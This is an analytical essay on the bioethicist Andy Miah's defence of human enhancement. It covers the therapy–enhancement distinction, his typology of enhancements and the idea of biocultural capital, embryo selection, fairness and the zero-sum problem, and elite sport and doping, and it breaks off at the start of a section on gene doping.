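# Andy Miah's defense of human enhancement and its place in transhumanist debates

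## Andy Miah and the debate over human enhancement

Andy Miah is a British bioethicist who came to the debate over human enhancement through sport. Since the early 2000s, he has argued that adults should be free to use technology to improve their bodies and minds, and that doing so can have positive value. Human enhancement means changing a body or mind to improve its capacities or appearance beyond what health requires. People disagree about where health ends, so they often disagree about which practices count as enhancement. Giubilini and Sanyal (2015) observe in *The Ethics of Human Enhancement* that the ethical debate has grown quickly since the turn of the century. Most of it concerns drugs, surgery and genetic techniques.

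### Laser eye surgery and the terms of the debate

To treat short sight, a surgeon uses a laser to reshape the cornea so that light focuses on the retina. Clinics measure the result with a reading chart. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London explains that "20/20" vision (6/6 in metric countries) is one line towards the bottom of that chart, and that most occupational tests, including those for pilots, require this level. The vast majority of laser patients reach that line or better. For those who do better, the surgeon has corrected a defect and, in the same procedure, given them sharper sight than the usual standard requires.

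Defenders of the therapy–enhancement distinction hold that restoring health differs morally from improving a healthy person. In their view, the two parts of this patient's result differ in kind, even though one operation produced both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025) points out that whether a technology is an enhancement depends on how it is used. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist but enhancement for a healthy one who wants a competitive edge.

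Philosophers distinguish treatment from enhancement in several ways, and these classify the laser patient's eye operation differently. If health means what is typical for people of the same age and sex, the operation is therapy up to typical sight and enhancement beyond that. If treatment means a response to a diagnosable malady, the whole operation is treatment, however sharp the resulting sight, because short sight is a malady. Only a patient who already saw normally would be getting an enhancement. Some writers count as treatment whatever the medical profession's standards of care endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises problems for each definition. Vaccination, for instance, can raise a healthy person's resistance above the normal range, yet few people want doctors to stop vaccinating.

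In *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache (2008) ask how internal to the body a change must be to count as an enhancement. If laser eye surgery counts, they ask whether contact lenses do too, or software that enlarges the text on a screen. They warn that without some requirement that the change be internal, every tool becomes an enhancement and the word stops being useful, but they concede that such a requirement is hard to define.

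Miah became more cautious about laser eye surgery as an example of enhancement. A 2011 chapter, *Ethics Issues Raised by Human Enhancement*, from BBVA OpenMind, opens with surgery that can give "better than perfect, high definition vision". Miah presented it, along with students' use of the stimulant Ritalin, as a sign that humanity is entering a "transhuman era". Two years later, in the talk *Justifying Human Enhancement: The Case for Posthumanity* (2013), Miah told the audience that clinics promise such vision "but only if you are lucky". The later wording is better, because 20/20 is only a mark on a chart and people who see better than that are still within the range of human eyesight. The example works best as a reminder of how ordinary some enhancement already is. In the same talk, Miah remarked that nobody finds laser eye surgery controversial. An opponent can accept that and still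 distinguish therapy from enhancement, since the same surgery can serve both purposes and they may deserve different moral treatment.

The larger positions in the debate differ over that extra sharpness. Transhumanism is the view that people should be able to use technology to overcome basic human limits such as ageing and restricted intelligence. For a transhumanist, better eyesight is a small early step that could lead to the posthuman, a future being whose capacities far exceed ours. Bioconservatism is opposition to altering human nature by technology, usually on grounds of dignity, giftedness or social equality. Almost nobody in the literature rejects new medical tools for healing, and bioconservatives accept repairing the patient's eyes. They object when medicine is used to remake people who are well.

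Many advocates of enhancement appeal to morphological freedom, a proposed right to modify one's own body or to refuse modification. *Alone With Our Thoughts* (2006), the abstract of a conference talk, describes defending this freedom as defending "consensual practices of genetic, prosthetic, and cognitive self-creation". Because the practices must be consensual, the right covers both a patient who wants sharper sight and one who prefers to keep wearing glasses, but it does not by itself settle what parents may choose for a child.

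Posthumanism, as distinct from transhumanism, is a family of theories that question fixed ideas of what a human being is, with or without enhancement technology. A posthumanist might care less about improving a patient's eyes than about why anyone took the "normal" eye as a measure of the human. Miah acknowledged in the 2013 talk that posthumanism need not involve enhancement and can be about ecology or the standing that societies give to particular ways of life. Miah nevertheless treats enhancement as a defining feature of posthuman life and asks people to think of themselves as "already posthuman". In Miah's work, "posthuman" therefore sometimes refers to the far-off beings that transhumanists imagine and sometimes to people whom technology has already changed.

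### The case for freedom and the case for restraint

Bostrom, a Swedish-born philosopher, has argued that societies should make enhancement technologies widely available and that individuals should largely decide for themselves which to use. The British philosopher John Harris went further in *Enhancing Evolution* (2007), arguing that if a change really makes people's lives better, they have a moral reason to pursue it and sometimes a duty. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and long-standing transhumanist, derived morphological freedom from rights that most liberals already accept, such as the right to one's own body and the right to seek happiness. He presented it as a right against interference, which also protects people who want to stay as they are.

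On the other side, the American bioethicist Leon Kass worries about what enhancement does to human activity. A student who practices an instrument understands, at least in part, how the practice produces the skill, whereas a person changed by a drug "plays no role at all" in the change, as Kass puts it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia). The political theorist Francis Fukuyama argued in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that equal rights rest on a shared human nature, and that states should regulate biotechnology before it alters that nature. Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, objects to the ambition behind enhancement. He argues that people who try to master their own and their children's talents lose the sense that those talents are partly a gift, and with it some of their humility and their solidarity with the less fortunate.

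The critics Kass, Fukuyama and Sandel all served on the US President's Council on Bioethics, chaired by Kass, when it published *Beyond Therapy* in 2003. *Beyond Therapy* is an ethical inquiry, not a plan for legislation. It accepts that people have good reasons to want better children, superior performance, longer youth and happier minds, and then considers what they might lose by getting them through biotechnology. Its discussion of performance draws heavily on athletics, the area Miah was working in at the time.

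The debate over human enhancement has more than two sides. Giubilini and Sanyal find three main positions (permissive, restrictive and conservative), and a person can favor strict limits on particular enhancements for reasons of safety or fairness without thinking that human nature is sacred. Miah belongs on the permissive side but disagrees with others there.

### Miah's career: from sport to enhancement in general

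Miah claims to have belonged to "the early scholarly transhumanist community" that formed around the end of the millennium, and names Bostrom, Sandberg and the artist and theorist Natasha Vita-More among its notable figures. Miah's publication record is consistent with this recollection. It includes an article with "transhuman ideals" in its title from 2003, when the academic literature was still small. Miah had finished a doctorate on bioethics, the philosophy of technology and genetic enhancement the year before.

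Miah's early work was about athletes, whom Miah regarded as frontrunners in enhancement. It led mainly to the book *Genetically Modified Athletes* (2004), a study of gene doping, the use of genetic technology to improve athletic performance. In an endorsement that the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Andy Miah* reproduces, Fukuyama praised the book for showing that the existing approach to doping is "inadequate on both practical and ethical grounds". The endorsement should be read only as agreement that the rules are failing, since a bioconservative can hold that view without accepting Miah's remedy.

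According to Miah, the subject widened because of the Human Genome Project and a shift in medicine towards speaking of ageing as a disease. That shift suggested that doctors might one day treat what everybody had taken to be an ordinary part of life. Miah began to write about making humanity more resilient and adaptable, and on topics far outside sport, such as the deletion of memories. A master's degree in medical law, taken after the doctorate, convinced Miah that the debate has to borrow from several disciplines. Miah's interest in law shows in the BBVA chapter, where Miah points out that medical regulators control many of the tools of enhancement. Anyone who wants a medical intervention for a non-medical purpose must therefore satisfy the standards of ordinary medical care, and Miah thought it unreasonable to expect a radical overhaul of that system.

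Miah taught media, bioethics and cyberculture at the University of Paisley, later the University of the West of Scotland, and became Professor of Ethics and Emerging Technologies there. Miah has held the Chair in Science Communication and Future Media at the University of Salford in Manchester since 2014, according to FutureEverything's *Profile*. SportAccord's *Andy Miah*, a 2026 speaker's biography, also lists that post.

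Andy Miah is a philosopher of enhancement who holds a chair in science communication. A 2009 newspaper profile, reprinted by the IEET as *Andy Miah profiled in the UK's Sunday Times* (2009), helps explain the connection. Miah was then teaching a course titled "Becoming Posthuman" and had just edited *Human Futures*, a book that uses art to imagine possibilities such as dating by DNA. "There are no communities based on genetic selection for us to study," Miah told the paper, and artists can give people something to argue about before such communities exist. Miah also wanted the public to help decide which science gets done. According to the University of Salford's *Prof Andy Miah*, Miah has more recently worked on artificial intelligence, esports, digital health and the metaverse, so most of Miah's writing on enhancement dates from the first two decades of his career.

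### The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies

Miah's clearest institutional tie to transhumanism is a fellowship at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a US nonprofit think tank that Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded in 2004. The institute describes its outlook as "technoprogressive". Its *2024 Progress Report & 2025 Plans* (2024) uses the word for the belief that technology can drive human progress if societies make it safe and distribute it fairly. The institute therefore asks which enhancements people should buy on the market and which they should receive through universal health plans, a question that a strict libertarian would not raise.

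The IEET presents the technoprogressive position as a middle way between "technophobes" and "anti-regulatory technophiles", but it is closer to transhumanism with conditions attached. In the same document, the IEET looks forward to healthy lives of well over a century and to people redesigning themselves and their children. It also describes bioconservatives as a coalition out to "forbid human enhancement", which is an opponent's description and fits a body like the President's Council badly.

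Miah took part in the IEET's conference on human enhancement and human rights at Stanford University in May 2006. The IEET's announcement, *Human Enhancement Technologies and Human Rights* (2005), warned that some bioethicists wanted a global treaty to ban enhancement as a crime against humanity. The best-known treaty proposal, made by the lawyer George Annas and colleagues in 2002, covered only cloning and inheritable genetic changes. In *Human Enhancement Technologies and Human Rights (25-28 May, 2006)*, Miah (2006) said he would speak on the "criminalisation of enhancement", in response to moves in the United States and elsewhere to treat enhancement as deviant behavior that calls for criminal law. The journalist Brian Alexander covered the meeting for MSNBC in *Is there a human right to be superhuman?* (2006) and asked Miah for comments on his paper.

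The fellowship seems to have been an affiliation rather than a job. Older biographies link it to particular themes. The Lifeboat Foundation lists Miah as "Fellow in Visions of Utopia and Dystopia", and Bionity's *Andy Miah* places the post in a program titled "Envisioning the Future", which dealt with images of posthumanity in fiction and popular culture. An IEET newsletter (2008) gives some idea of what the fellowship involved. The institute advertised Miah's talks that autumn as its own speaker events, including a London debate on enhancing the body with the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey. It also announced that Miah would chair a meeting in Glasgow on the "Biopolitics of Pop Culture" the following summer. By September 2009 the plan had changed, and the IEET's *Biopolitics of Popular Culture Seminar* (2009) advertised a one-day event in Irvine, California, for that December.

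Miah wrote little for the institute by comparison. In May 2009 its website posted the opening of *Make me a superhero* (2009), a short essay on why people alter their bodies, with a link to the rest elsewhere. His 2003 article on transhuman ideals appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which the institute now publishes under a new name, but the institute was not founded until a year after the article appeared. In 2008 the journal printed papers from the Stanford conference, but not Miah's.

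Miah's fellowship is still formally current. The IEET's *Senior Fellows* page listed Miah as of May 2026, and Miah's profile at The Conversation, which mentions esports posts that began in 2020, also gives the title. Neither is good evidence of activity. The institute's entry for Miah is out of date, and its list still includes Marshall Brain, who died in 2024. Salford's page on Miah doesn't mention the institute. According to the IEET's *Research Programs*, other people now carry out the institute's funded research in fixed-term posts with universities in Turin and Boston.

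Being a fellow of the institute does not commit Miah to a particular position. Fellows have held a wide range of views, and not all call themselves transhumanists. Kristi Scott (2009), in *Andy Miah, Sports Doping, and the Enhancement Enlightenment*, reported that Miah "refuses to be pigeonholed" because he felt that labels create boundaries. She also reported that he was trying at the time to get Olympic committees to listen to him.

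### Main works on enhancement

Two pieces from 2013 share a main title, so it helps to keep the chapter and the talk apart.

- 2003: "Be Very Afraid: Cyborg Athletes, Transhuman Ideals & Posthumanity", an article in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.
- 2004: *Genetically Modified Athletes*, the book on gene doping.
- 2008: "Engineering Greater Resilience or Radical Transhuman Enhancement?", which sorts enhancements into types, and "Letter to Utopia", a reply to Bostrom. Miah (2008), in *Studies in Ethics, Law and Technology*, introduces both.
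- 2008: *Human Futures: Art in an Age of Uncertainty*, as editor.
- 2009: *Human Enhancement: A Reply to Mehlman*, a letter that names "biocultural capital" as the principal justification for enhancement. The term is Miah's, for the advantages, experiences and marks of identity that people gain by altering their biology.
- 2009: *Make me a superhero*, the short essay on body enhancement.
- 2011: "Ethical Issues Raised by Human Enhancements", the BBVA chapter, largely a survey of the debate.
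- 2013: *Justifying Human Enhancement: The Accumulation of Biocultural Capital*, a chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader*.
- 2013: *Justifying Human Enhancement: The Case for Posthumanity*, the conference talk.
- 2019: "Enhancing Evolution: The Transhuman Case for Gene Doping", a handbook chapter.
- 2020: "Life Extension and Immortality", in *The Bloomsbury Handbook of Posthumanism*.

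## Why Miah thinks people should be free to enhance themselves

Miah argues that medicine has never been limited to repair, whereas people who want to restrict enhancement usually rely at some point on the idea that repair is its purpose. *Ethical Issues Raised by Human Enhancements* (Miah, 2011) points out that doctors vaccinate healthy children and that many countries put fluoride in tap water to protect people's teeth. Fertility treatment is also an established part of medicine, although people still argue about whether it belongs there. Miah concludes that medicine should make people well for the kind of life they want to lead. For example, a dancer who sees a physiotherapist wants to dance again, so a treatment that left her able only to walk would have failed her.

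Miah took the argument further in a chapter for *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), an anthology by two leading transhumanists, More and Vita-More. If a doctor gave a healthy fifty-year-old a treatment that stops Alzheimer's disease from developing, that would be preventive medicine, but the patient might also live and stay healthy for longer than is typical of human beings. Miah describes such treatment both as an extension of the pursuit of health and as enhancement "in the strongest possible terms". Because prevention means treating people before they fall ill, he thinks it makes the therapy–enhancement distinction redundant.

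That conclusion is too strong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes, the same technology can be used for both therapy and enhancement, as laser eye surgery is, without erasing the difference between them. Someone who defends the distinction can count disease prevention as medicine, which Miah says is close to what doctors already do, without counting a ballerina's body sculpting. Fluoride is also an awkward precedent for an argument about freedom, since governments add it to everybody's water, and Miah grants that critics object to the loss of choice. The medical examples support the narrower claim that a government shouldn't ban an enhancement just because the person receiving it is healthy.

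One such reason is the fear of a slippery slope. In May 2007, as part of a European policy advisory group, Miah watched surgeons in France place an electrode in the brain of a man in his eighties with Parkinson's disease. A wire connected it to a battery in his chest. Miah (2009), in *Medicalization, Biomedicalization, or Biotechnologization?*, recalls that the group had to consider tiny wireless successors, which might also change how people eat or let a state track them. Some people would withhold permanent implants from Parkinson's patients to prevent such uses. In the chapter for More and Vita-More, Miah answers that this argument works only if regulators cannot enforce limits. The answer is reasonable, but Miah then needs a workable line between uses, and the line between treating Parkinson's and altering a healthy person's appetite looks much like the one he calls redundant.

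### Three types of enhancement

Miah distinguishes between types of enhancement rather than treating it as a single thing to permit or forbid. Miah (2008) complained in *Engineering Greater Resilience or Radical Transhuman Enhancement* that earlier writers had said too little about the forms enhancement could take, and proposed three types. The 2011 essay revised the list as follows.

| Type | Miah's examples |
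| --- | --- |
| 1. Health-related resilience | Fluoridated tap water, inoculation |
| 2. Lifestyle functional capacities | Breast enhancement, added height |
| 3a. Beyond what is typical of the species: extended human capabilities | Added height |
| 3b. Beyond what is typical of the species: new functions within known biological possibility | Flight |
| 3c. Beyond what is typical of the species: new functions outside known biological possibility | Living without gravity |

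Height appears twice in the table because an enhancement's type depends on its use. A few extra centimeters may help someone in a career, while a much larger increase would take them outside the human range. A prosthetic leg that lets a disabled person walk belongs to the first two types, and one that lets its user outrun anyone with natural legs belongs to the third. Exercise could also count as either resilience or lifestyle. Miah adds that the types do not correspond to degrees of ethical concern, so an intervention is not more objectionable just because it is lower in the table.

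The typology limits what the examples from ordinary medicine can prove. Miah said in 2008 that a justification for one form of enhancement may not justify another as well. Vaccination is therefore a good precedent for new ways to resist disease but a poor one for cosmetic surgery, which Miah placed in the second type at most. He also thought most present-day enhancement belongs at the modest end of the typology, and he left the stranger possibilities in the third type largely out of applied ethics.

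Before anyone can sell an enhancement, somebody has to try it on healthy people, and Miah also conceded that the old medical principle of doing no harm "remains robust at the point of innovation". A sick volunteer may gain enough from an experimental treatment to justify its dangers, but a healthy one has less to gain and more to lose. In 2011 Miah suggested that researchers might avoid this problem if they developed a treatment for patients and found that it lifted them above the normal level. That would still not show whether the treatment is safe for healthy people.

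### Biocultural capital

In 2009, Miah argued that even if every ban on enhancement were unjustified, enhancement might still not be worth having. He was replying to Maxwell Mehlman, an American professor of law and bioethics. Mehlman's article *Biomedical Enhancements*, in Issues in Science and Technology, had argued that bans would be both unworkable and unjustifiable. Drug laws punish people for making, selling or possessing a substance, but the benefit of an enhancement can outlast the substance, as muscle outlasts the steroids that helped build it. The police would have to look for past use, which Mehlman thought would mean testing ordinary citizens as intrusively as elite athletes. A ban would also deprive society of the benefits of steadier surgeons and more alert drivers.

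Miah agreed with all this, but in a letter in the magazine's *Forum* (2009) he called it only "the negative case". He wanted people to accept enhancement because it adds something to human life, and said its main justification was the accumulation of biocultural capital.

The term adapts an idea from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Cultural capital is people's knowledge and skill in areas such as art, sport and science, which Bourdieu thought they also carry in their bodies, in how they walk, talk and dress. In a 2007 note, Miah traced the new term to the "symbolic" and "embodied" kinds of cultural capital. In the anthology chapter, Miah extends the idea to biological changes that help people pursue their goals. For Bourdieu, people turn their bodies into social assets by labor. Taking a pill requires almost no labor, so Miah widens "labor" to include the body's own adaptation, such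 as putting up with side effects. Bourdieu also tied cultural capital to social class, but Miah expects enhancement to cross class lines, citing cosmetic surgery as some evidence while granting that it can be expensive.

Both changes weaken the idea. Enduring a stimulant's side effects doesn't make anyone more attentive in the way that practicing makes a violinist better. Class was also central to Bourdieu's account of why cultural capital is an advantage, because it sets its owners apart from people who lack it. If enhancement spread evenly across the classes, it would be less clear why it should count as capital.

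In the 2013 talk, Miah gives three motives for seeking biocultural capital. The first is function, as when people take drugs to concentrate. The second is creative expression, which ranges from make-up to cosmetic surgery. The third is ritual, by which people set themselves apart or show that they belong to a group. His examples of ritual are tattoos, scarification and the Japanese "bagel heads", who have saline injected into their foreheads that causes a temporary ring-shaped swelling. One act can serve all three motives. Someone who takes ecstasy at a nightclub may want to dance all night, feel something new and join in with the crowd.

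Later in the same talk, Miah says that freedom from ill health and from the body's debilitating limits is "the principal justification for human enhancement". This differs from the 2009 letter's answer and supports different practices. Freedom from illness is a strong reason to develop resistance to disease, but it gives people almost no reason to get a tattoo. Biocultural capital does give them a reason, but a weaker one, because the fact that people want something does not show that it is good for them.

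Miah replies that people rarely have to justify their tastes. In the chapter, he compares asking for a moral justification of enhancement with asking what value someone gains from hearing a Bob Dylan song or walking around a Frank Gehry building. He admits that surgery is a greater commitment than music. The comparison is a good answer to critics who want proof of benefit before allowing an adult to choose, a demand Miah associates with the philosopher Michael Hauskeller. It is weaker as a positive case for enhancement, because a listener can turn off a song they dislike, while Miah himself says that the risk of regret may be a reason to avoid permanent changes.

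The appeal to taste also explains why Miah denies that any enhancement is good for everyone. A ballerina might want more strength in particular muscles and a motorcyclist a more durable skull, but neither has much use for the other's enhancement. Miah also imagines altering his own digestion so that he could eat unhealthy food without harm. People who don't want such food wouldn't consider this an improvement. He sees a drawback even for those who do, since a twelve-year-old who could live on McDonald's might never develop a taste for anything else.

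If no enhancement is good for everyone, it is hard to see how anyone could have a general duty to enhance, as Harris thinks people sometimes do. Miah also says that the state should not impose enhancements. Mehlman is less strict and would sometimes require them in combat or dangerous jobs. But Miah does not consistently hold that no enhancement is good for everyone. In the talk, he makes an exception for purely biological benefits such as healthier gums, and he says that "being smarter improves your life" without saying whose life or what kind. The claim that value depends on the person fits the second type of enhancement much better than the first.

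Critics also worry that free choice would make people more alike. Miah shares the worry up to a point. According to the summary of his 2009 essay on body enhancement, he welcomes the technology provided that people don't all end up "looking, and thinking, and acting the same". But in the letter to Issues in Science and Technology, he predicts that people will individualize their bodies as they now do their clothes, and says the trouble with enhancement today is that it offers too few options. The comparison with clothes also supports the critics, because fashions make people dress alike. Miah concedes in the later chapter that there may be short-term fashions in body modification, and mentions the popularity of nose reshaping and leg lengthening in China.

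### Choices for oneself and choices for a child

These arguments concern adults who change themselves. In the 2013 chapter, Miah says that his argument does not extend to a freedom to modify others, such as by genetically engineering embryos. In a note, he also leaves adolescents aside, though he suggests that some might be able to consent under the test of "Gillick competence". This English legal standard, from a 1985 case, allows children under 16 to agree to medical treatment if they understand it well enough.

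Six years earlier, Miah (2007) concluded in *Genetic Selection for Enhanced Health Characteristics* that individuals should be free to use genetic tests to select for better-than-normal health, but that institutions should not use such tests to select or discriminate. For instance, once a boy is Gillick competent, he may take a test for sporting potential, but his coach may neither administer it nor ask for the result. The abstract shows that Miah also meant to include tests on embryos before implantation, a choice parents make before a child exists. He argues there that testing lets people accumulate biocultural capital and that the burden of proof lies with those who would prohibit it. In the 2013 talk, Miah again welcomed "selecting out disabilities" by preimplantation genetic diagnosis, in which a clinic tests embryos created by IVF and transfers only some of them to the womb. The talk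 and the chapter date from the same year, so a change of mind is unlikely to explain the difference.

Selecting an embryo differs from modifying one. A scientist who edits an embryo changes something that may become a person, and that person could later complain that the change left them worse off. Parents who select an embryo choose which of several possible children to have. The child they choose cannot complain that another choice would have been better for them, because it would have produced somebody else. Selection therefore does not modify others, and Miah can support it without contradicting the chapter.

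Selection and editing also differ in safety. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) argue against heritable editing for at least the next ten years, partly because an edit may reach only some of the embryo's cells or cause unintended changes that later generations inherit. Selection does not change any DNA. The law reflects some of this caution. No country currently allows heritable embryo editing, according to The Guardian (2026), and 70 have laws against it. But the safety objection would weaken if the technique improved, and Miah's exclusion of embryo engineering does not depend on that objection.

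Selection isn't self-regarding either, which is the harder problem. In 2009 Miah suggested that choosing a child's sex might count as enhancing the parents' "procreative capacity". That describes the parents' side, but the child has to live with the result. If biocultural capital is something people gain by shaping themselves, a trait their parents select is a poor example of it. Miah's two positions are compatible, but the argument from self-regarding choice supports only one of them. To defend embryo selection, he has to rely on the burden of proof or on a separate argument about reproductive freedom.

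The American philosopher Joel Feinberg held that children have a right to an "open future": adults should not close off options that children are entitled to choose among when they grow up. This principle might seem to cover both editing and selecting embryos. Miah summarizes it as a reason to restrict modifications that narrow a person's prospects, and discusses it mainly as a matter of prudence for people who enhance themselves. Applied to embryos, it sets different limits from Miah's. Muscle that suits endurance running is less suited to sprinting, so an edit that favored it would improve the child's prospects in one sport and reduce them in the other. An edit that only prevented a serious disease would leave the child with more options, so the principle gives no reason to exclude it. The principle is harder to apply to selection, since a child born with endurance muscle never had a sprinter's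 prospects to lose. It still counts against parents who select an embryo for running and then allow the child to do nothing else.

The open future argument does not resolve one difficulty with selecting against disability. Miah argued in 2011 that health is partly social, and that societies must change so that exclusion does not make disability worse. On that view, society causes some of what parents hope to avoid by testing embryos.

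### Fairness and the zero-sum problem

People who can't afford enhancement gain little from the right to enhance themselves, and public money spent on enhancement can't be spent on the sick. In the 2011 essay, Miah accepted that patients should come first, but argued that making future generations more resistant to illness would reduce the burden on health care, so that a society perhaps "cannot afford not to enhance humanity". If so, a public system could offer enhancements to everybody on much the same terms as treatment, which would help keep enhancements from widening the gap between rich and poor.

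The saving is plausible for the first type of enhancement, but Miah gives no figures, and he warns in the same essay that longer lives will strain pensions and health insurance. The argument hardly works for the second type. A ballerina's stronger muscles do not save a health service money, and if their value depends on her particular goals, other taxpayers may fairly ask why they should pay for them.

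In his 2013 anthology chapter, Miah still thought public funding might be preferable, but he now predicted that people's desires would exceed any public budget and that enhancement would therefore develop as a commercial market. Fukuyama objected that such a market would turn life into a commodity. Miah replied that people already pay for surrogacy and donated eggs, so the disagreement is about how much of life to commodify. He also cited a website that auctioned eggs and sperm as a reasonable ground for concern about a free market in biology.

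Miah speaks most frankly about justice in the 2013 talk, where he says that no credible system of justice can justify raising the upper level of human functioning while it fails to protect fundamental needs. He also says that getting more people to take part in democracy would be the biggest collective enhancement of all. In his view, enhancement does not have to compete with protecting fundamental needs, and it does not have to benefit only the privileged, since some research suggests that people on lower incomes would gain most from a higher IQ. He does not name the research. Even if it is right, a commercial market may never sell the enhancement to poorer people at a price they can afford.

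Equal access would not remove every difficulty. Miah points out that if everybody became taller or faster, no one would gain an advantage over others, and only the idea of what is normal would change. He calls this the zero-sum problem.

In an invented example, ten equally able colleagues compete for one promotion worth £20,000, so each has a one-in-ten chance, worth £2,000. Taking a stimulant makes a colleague three times as likely to win as any rival who does not take it, but its price, lost sleep and side effects amount to a £500 loss. If only one colleague takes it, that person's chance rises to three in twelve, worth £5,000, or £4,500 after the loss. The others then have good reason to follow. Once all ten take it, each is back to one chance in ten, now worth £1,500 after the loss, which is £500 less than if nobody had taken it. But anyone who stops alone has only one chance in 28, worth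 about £714.

Nobody in the example is forced to take the drug, but refusing it lowers a person's chance of getting the job. This is a problem for an argument that rests on free choice. In *Human Enhancement in Performative Cultures*, Miah (2009) said that the ethical debate must consider athletes who enhance because they feel coerced. In the 2013 chapter, he sets coercion aside in a note, saying only that people may not all feel coerced into the same enhancements. Such variety helps when people want different things, but the ten colleagues all want the same job.

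The example leaves out any benefit beyond the contest. If the stimulant also made the ten do better work, their employer and customers would gain, and perhaps the workers too. Mehlman makes a similar point about sport in Issues in Science and Technology, where he says that performances still get better when every competitor improves. Miah makes an exception for intelligence, because the world would be better off overall if everyone were cleverer, unless people became less empathetic or altruistic in the process.

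Biocultural capital is subject to the zero-sum problem to the extent that it is a positional good, one whose value to its owner depends on others having less of it. Miah describes its accumulation as acquiring things that "distinguish one person from another", and once called it "a mode of conspicuous consumption", which suggests that it is largely positional. But people can differ without outranking each other. A tattoo that marks membership of a group is worth more to its wearer when other members have it too. The motorcyclist's stronger skull would protect her just as well if every rider had one. The ballerina's new strength gives her an advantage at an audition only if her rivals lack it, but she may enjoy dancing more even if they have it too.

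Biocultural capital most resembles capital when people use it to gain jobs and status, but this is also when it is most positional. Miah appeals to this use in his 2009 letter, where he says that cultural capital matters more in an economic downturn, when people compete harder for work. Enhancements that would keep their value if everyone had them, such as resistance to disease, are easy to defend as improvements in health without the idea of biocultural capital.

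## Elite sport as the test of the argument

Miah thought elite athletes were the best evidence that transhumanism was already part of ordinary life, because they openly seek an advantage over one another. He made the argument in his 2003 article on transhuman ideals, which the sports-ethics initiative Play the Game reprinted as *Be Very Afraid* (2004). The title is a line from *The Fly*, a film about a scientist who turns into an insect. Miah used it to argue against imagining technology the way the film does.

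The paper begins by explaining why transhumanists struggle to persuade people. They tend to talk about distant technologies such as cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, and people who find these fanciful see no reason to take the philosophy seriously. Miah concludes that transhumanists should point to a posthuman present instead of a posthuman future, by finding an everyday practice in which people already accept altering the body.

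Miah rejects medicine, the seemingly obvious test case, because doctors present each change as a repair and patients come to see the result as normal. He writes that IVF would have seemed unnatural in the 1960s, but some people now regard it as a form of support that doesn't challenge their idea of a human being. Cosmetic surgery comes closer to what he wants, but only a minority of people have it.

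Miah thinks elite sport does better because it rewards people for going beyond what anyone could do before. Athletes eat abnormal diets and sleep in chambers that imitate high altitude. The British hurdler Colin Jackson had running shoes modeled on the shape of his feet. Miah concludes that athletes are already posthuman and that the public admires them for it. He thinks the ban on doping reflects a general caution about drugs rather than an objection to exceeding human limits. Because he thought athletes were reaching the limits of the unenhanced body, he also predicted that sport would have to accept "drugs and much more" if they were to keep surpassing their predecessors.

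The conclusion holds only in a weak sense of "posthuman". In the same paper, Miah cites Max More's idea that posthuman capacities will exceed ours as ours exceed an ape's, and no sprinter surpasses other people to that degree. When an unmodified runner breaks a record, the run shows that such a speed was already within human capacity. The argument is more plausible as a claim about attitudes, since people who cheer for highly engineered athletes may find enhancement easier to accept elsewhere. But many spectators may admire athletes because they believe the athletes are unaltered.

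Miah later dropped the contrast with medicine. In 2003 he wrote that medicine "has always been about repair rather than enhancement", although he also suggested in the same paper that it had already gone beyond repair. By 2011 he thought it "misleading" to say that medicine had always been limited to repair. The later view is better history, but it removes sport's special role in the argument, because transhumanists don't need athletes to make enhancement seem ordinary if doctors have long enhanced healthy people without much protest.

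### Altitude chambers and blood doping

Red blood cells carry oxygen to the muscles, so endurance athletes want more of them. An athlete who sleeps in a chamber with thin air makes extra cells, as people do in the mountains. In blood doping, a doctor removes some of the athlete's blood, waits for the body to replace it and returns it before a race. In 2003 sports authorities allowed the chambers but banned blood doping. Miah argued that the two had "precisely the same kind of consequence" and that nobody had given a persuasive reason for treating them differently.

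There are possible reasons to ban blood transfusions but allow altitude training. A transfusion raises the number of red cells at once and can raise it past the point at which the body would stop making them, which thickens the blood and strains the heart. Thin air is also hard to prohibit when some athletes live at altitude. Neither reason depends on the distinction between natural and artificial methods, which Miah attacks.

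Even if both reasons fail, sport could become consistent by banning both methods, so an appeal to consistency supports a ban as well as it supports Miah's tolerance. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) came close to banning both. According to Miah's memorandum to British MPs, which Parliament published in 2007 in its *Select Committee on Science and Technology Written Evidence*, WADA could ban a method that met two of three conditions: it harmed health, it enhanced performance, or it went against the "spirit of sport". In 2006 WADA's ethics panel, chaired by the American bioethicist Thomas Murray, found that a ban on altitude chambers would be consistent with these rules. Many sports scientists and doctors objected, and WADA left the chambers legal.

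It is also unclear how much enhancement such an argument would permit. *How Close Are We to Gene Doping?* warns that replacing prohibition with a laissez-faire approach would lead people to accept every method of enhancement, including surgery. Miah has never asked for that, but he then needs a reason to set a limit, and comparing two methods doesn't provide one.

The argument from what sport rewards has a different weakness. The 2003 paper sets moral views of technology aside as "irrelevant in this discussion", so it describes only what sport does. To show what sport should allow, Miah would have to show that exceeding limits is what makes sport worth having. His memorandum contains evidence against this. In the 1980s, officials changed the javelin because throws were starting to land dangerously close to the spectators. In the late 1990s, the International Tennis Federation wanted to curb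 the serve in the men's game because returns had become so difficult that people might stop watching. In both cases, officials were willing to limit performance for something they valued more.

### Gene doping and Miah's proposals

A doctor might one day add a gene to an athlete's muscles without leaving a foreign drug for a laboratory to find. WADA banned this practice, called gene doping, in 2003, before anyone was known to have tried it. Miah had already questioned the case for a ban in *Why I...Believe That Genetically Engineered Athletes Might Not Be Cheating* (2001), a newspaper article published the week Olympic medical officials met to discuss the subject.

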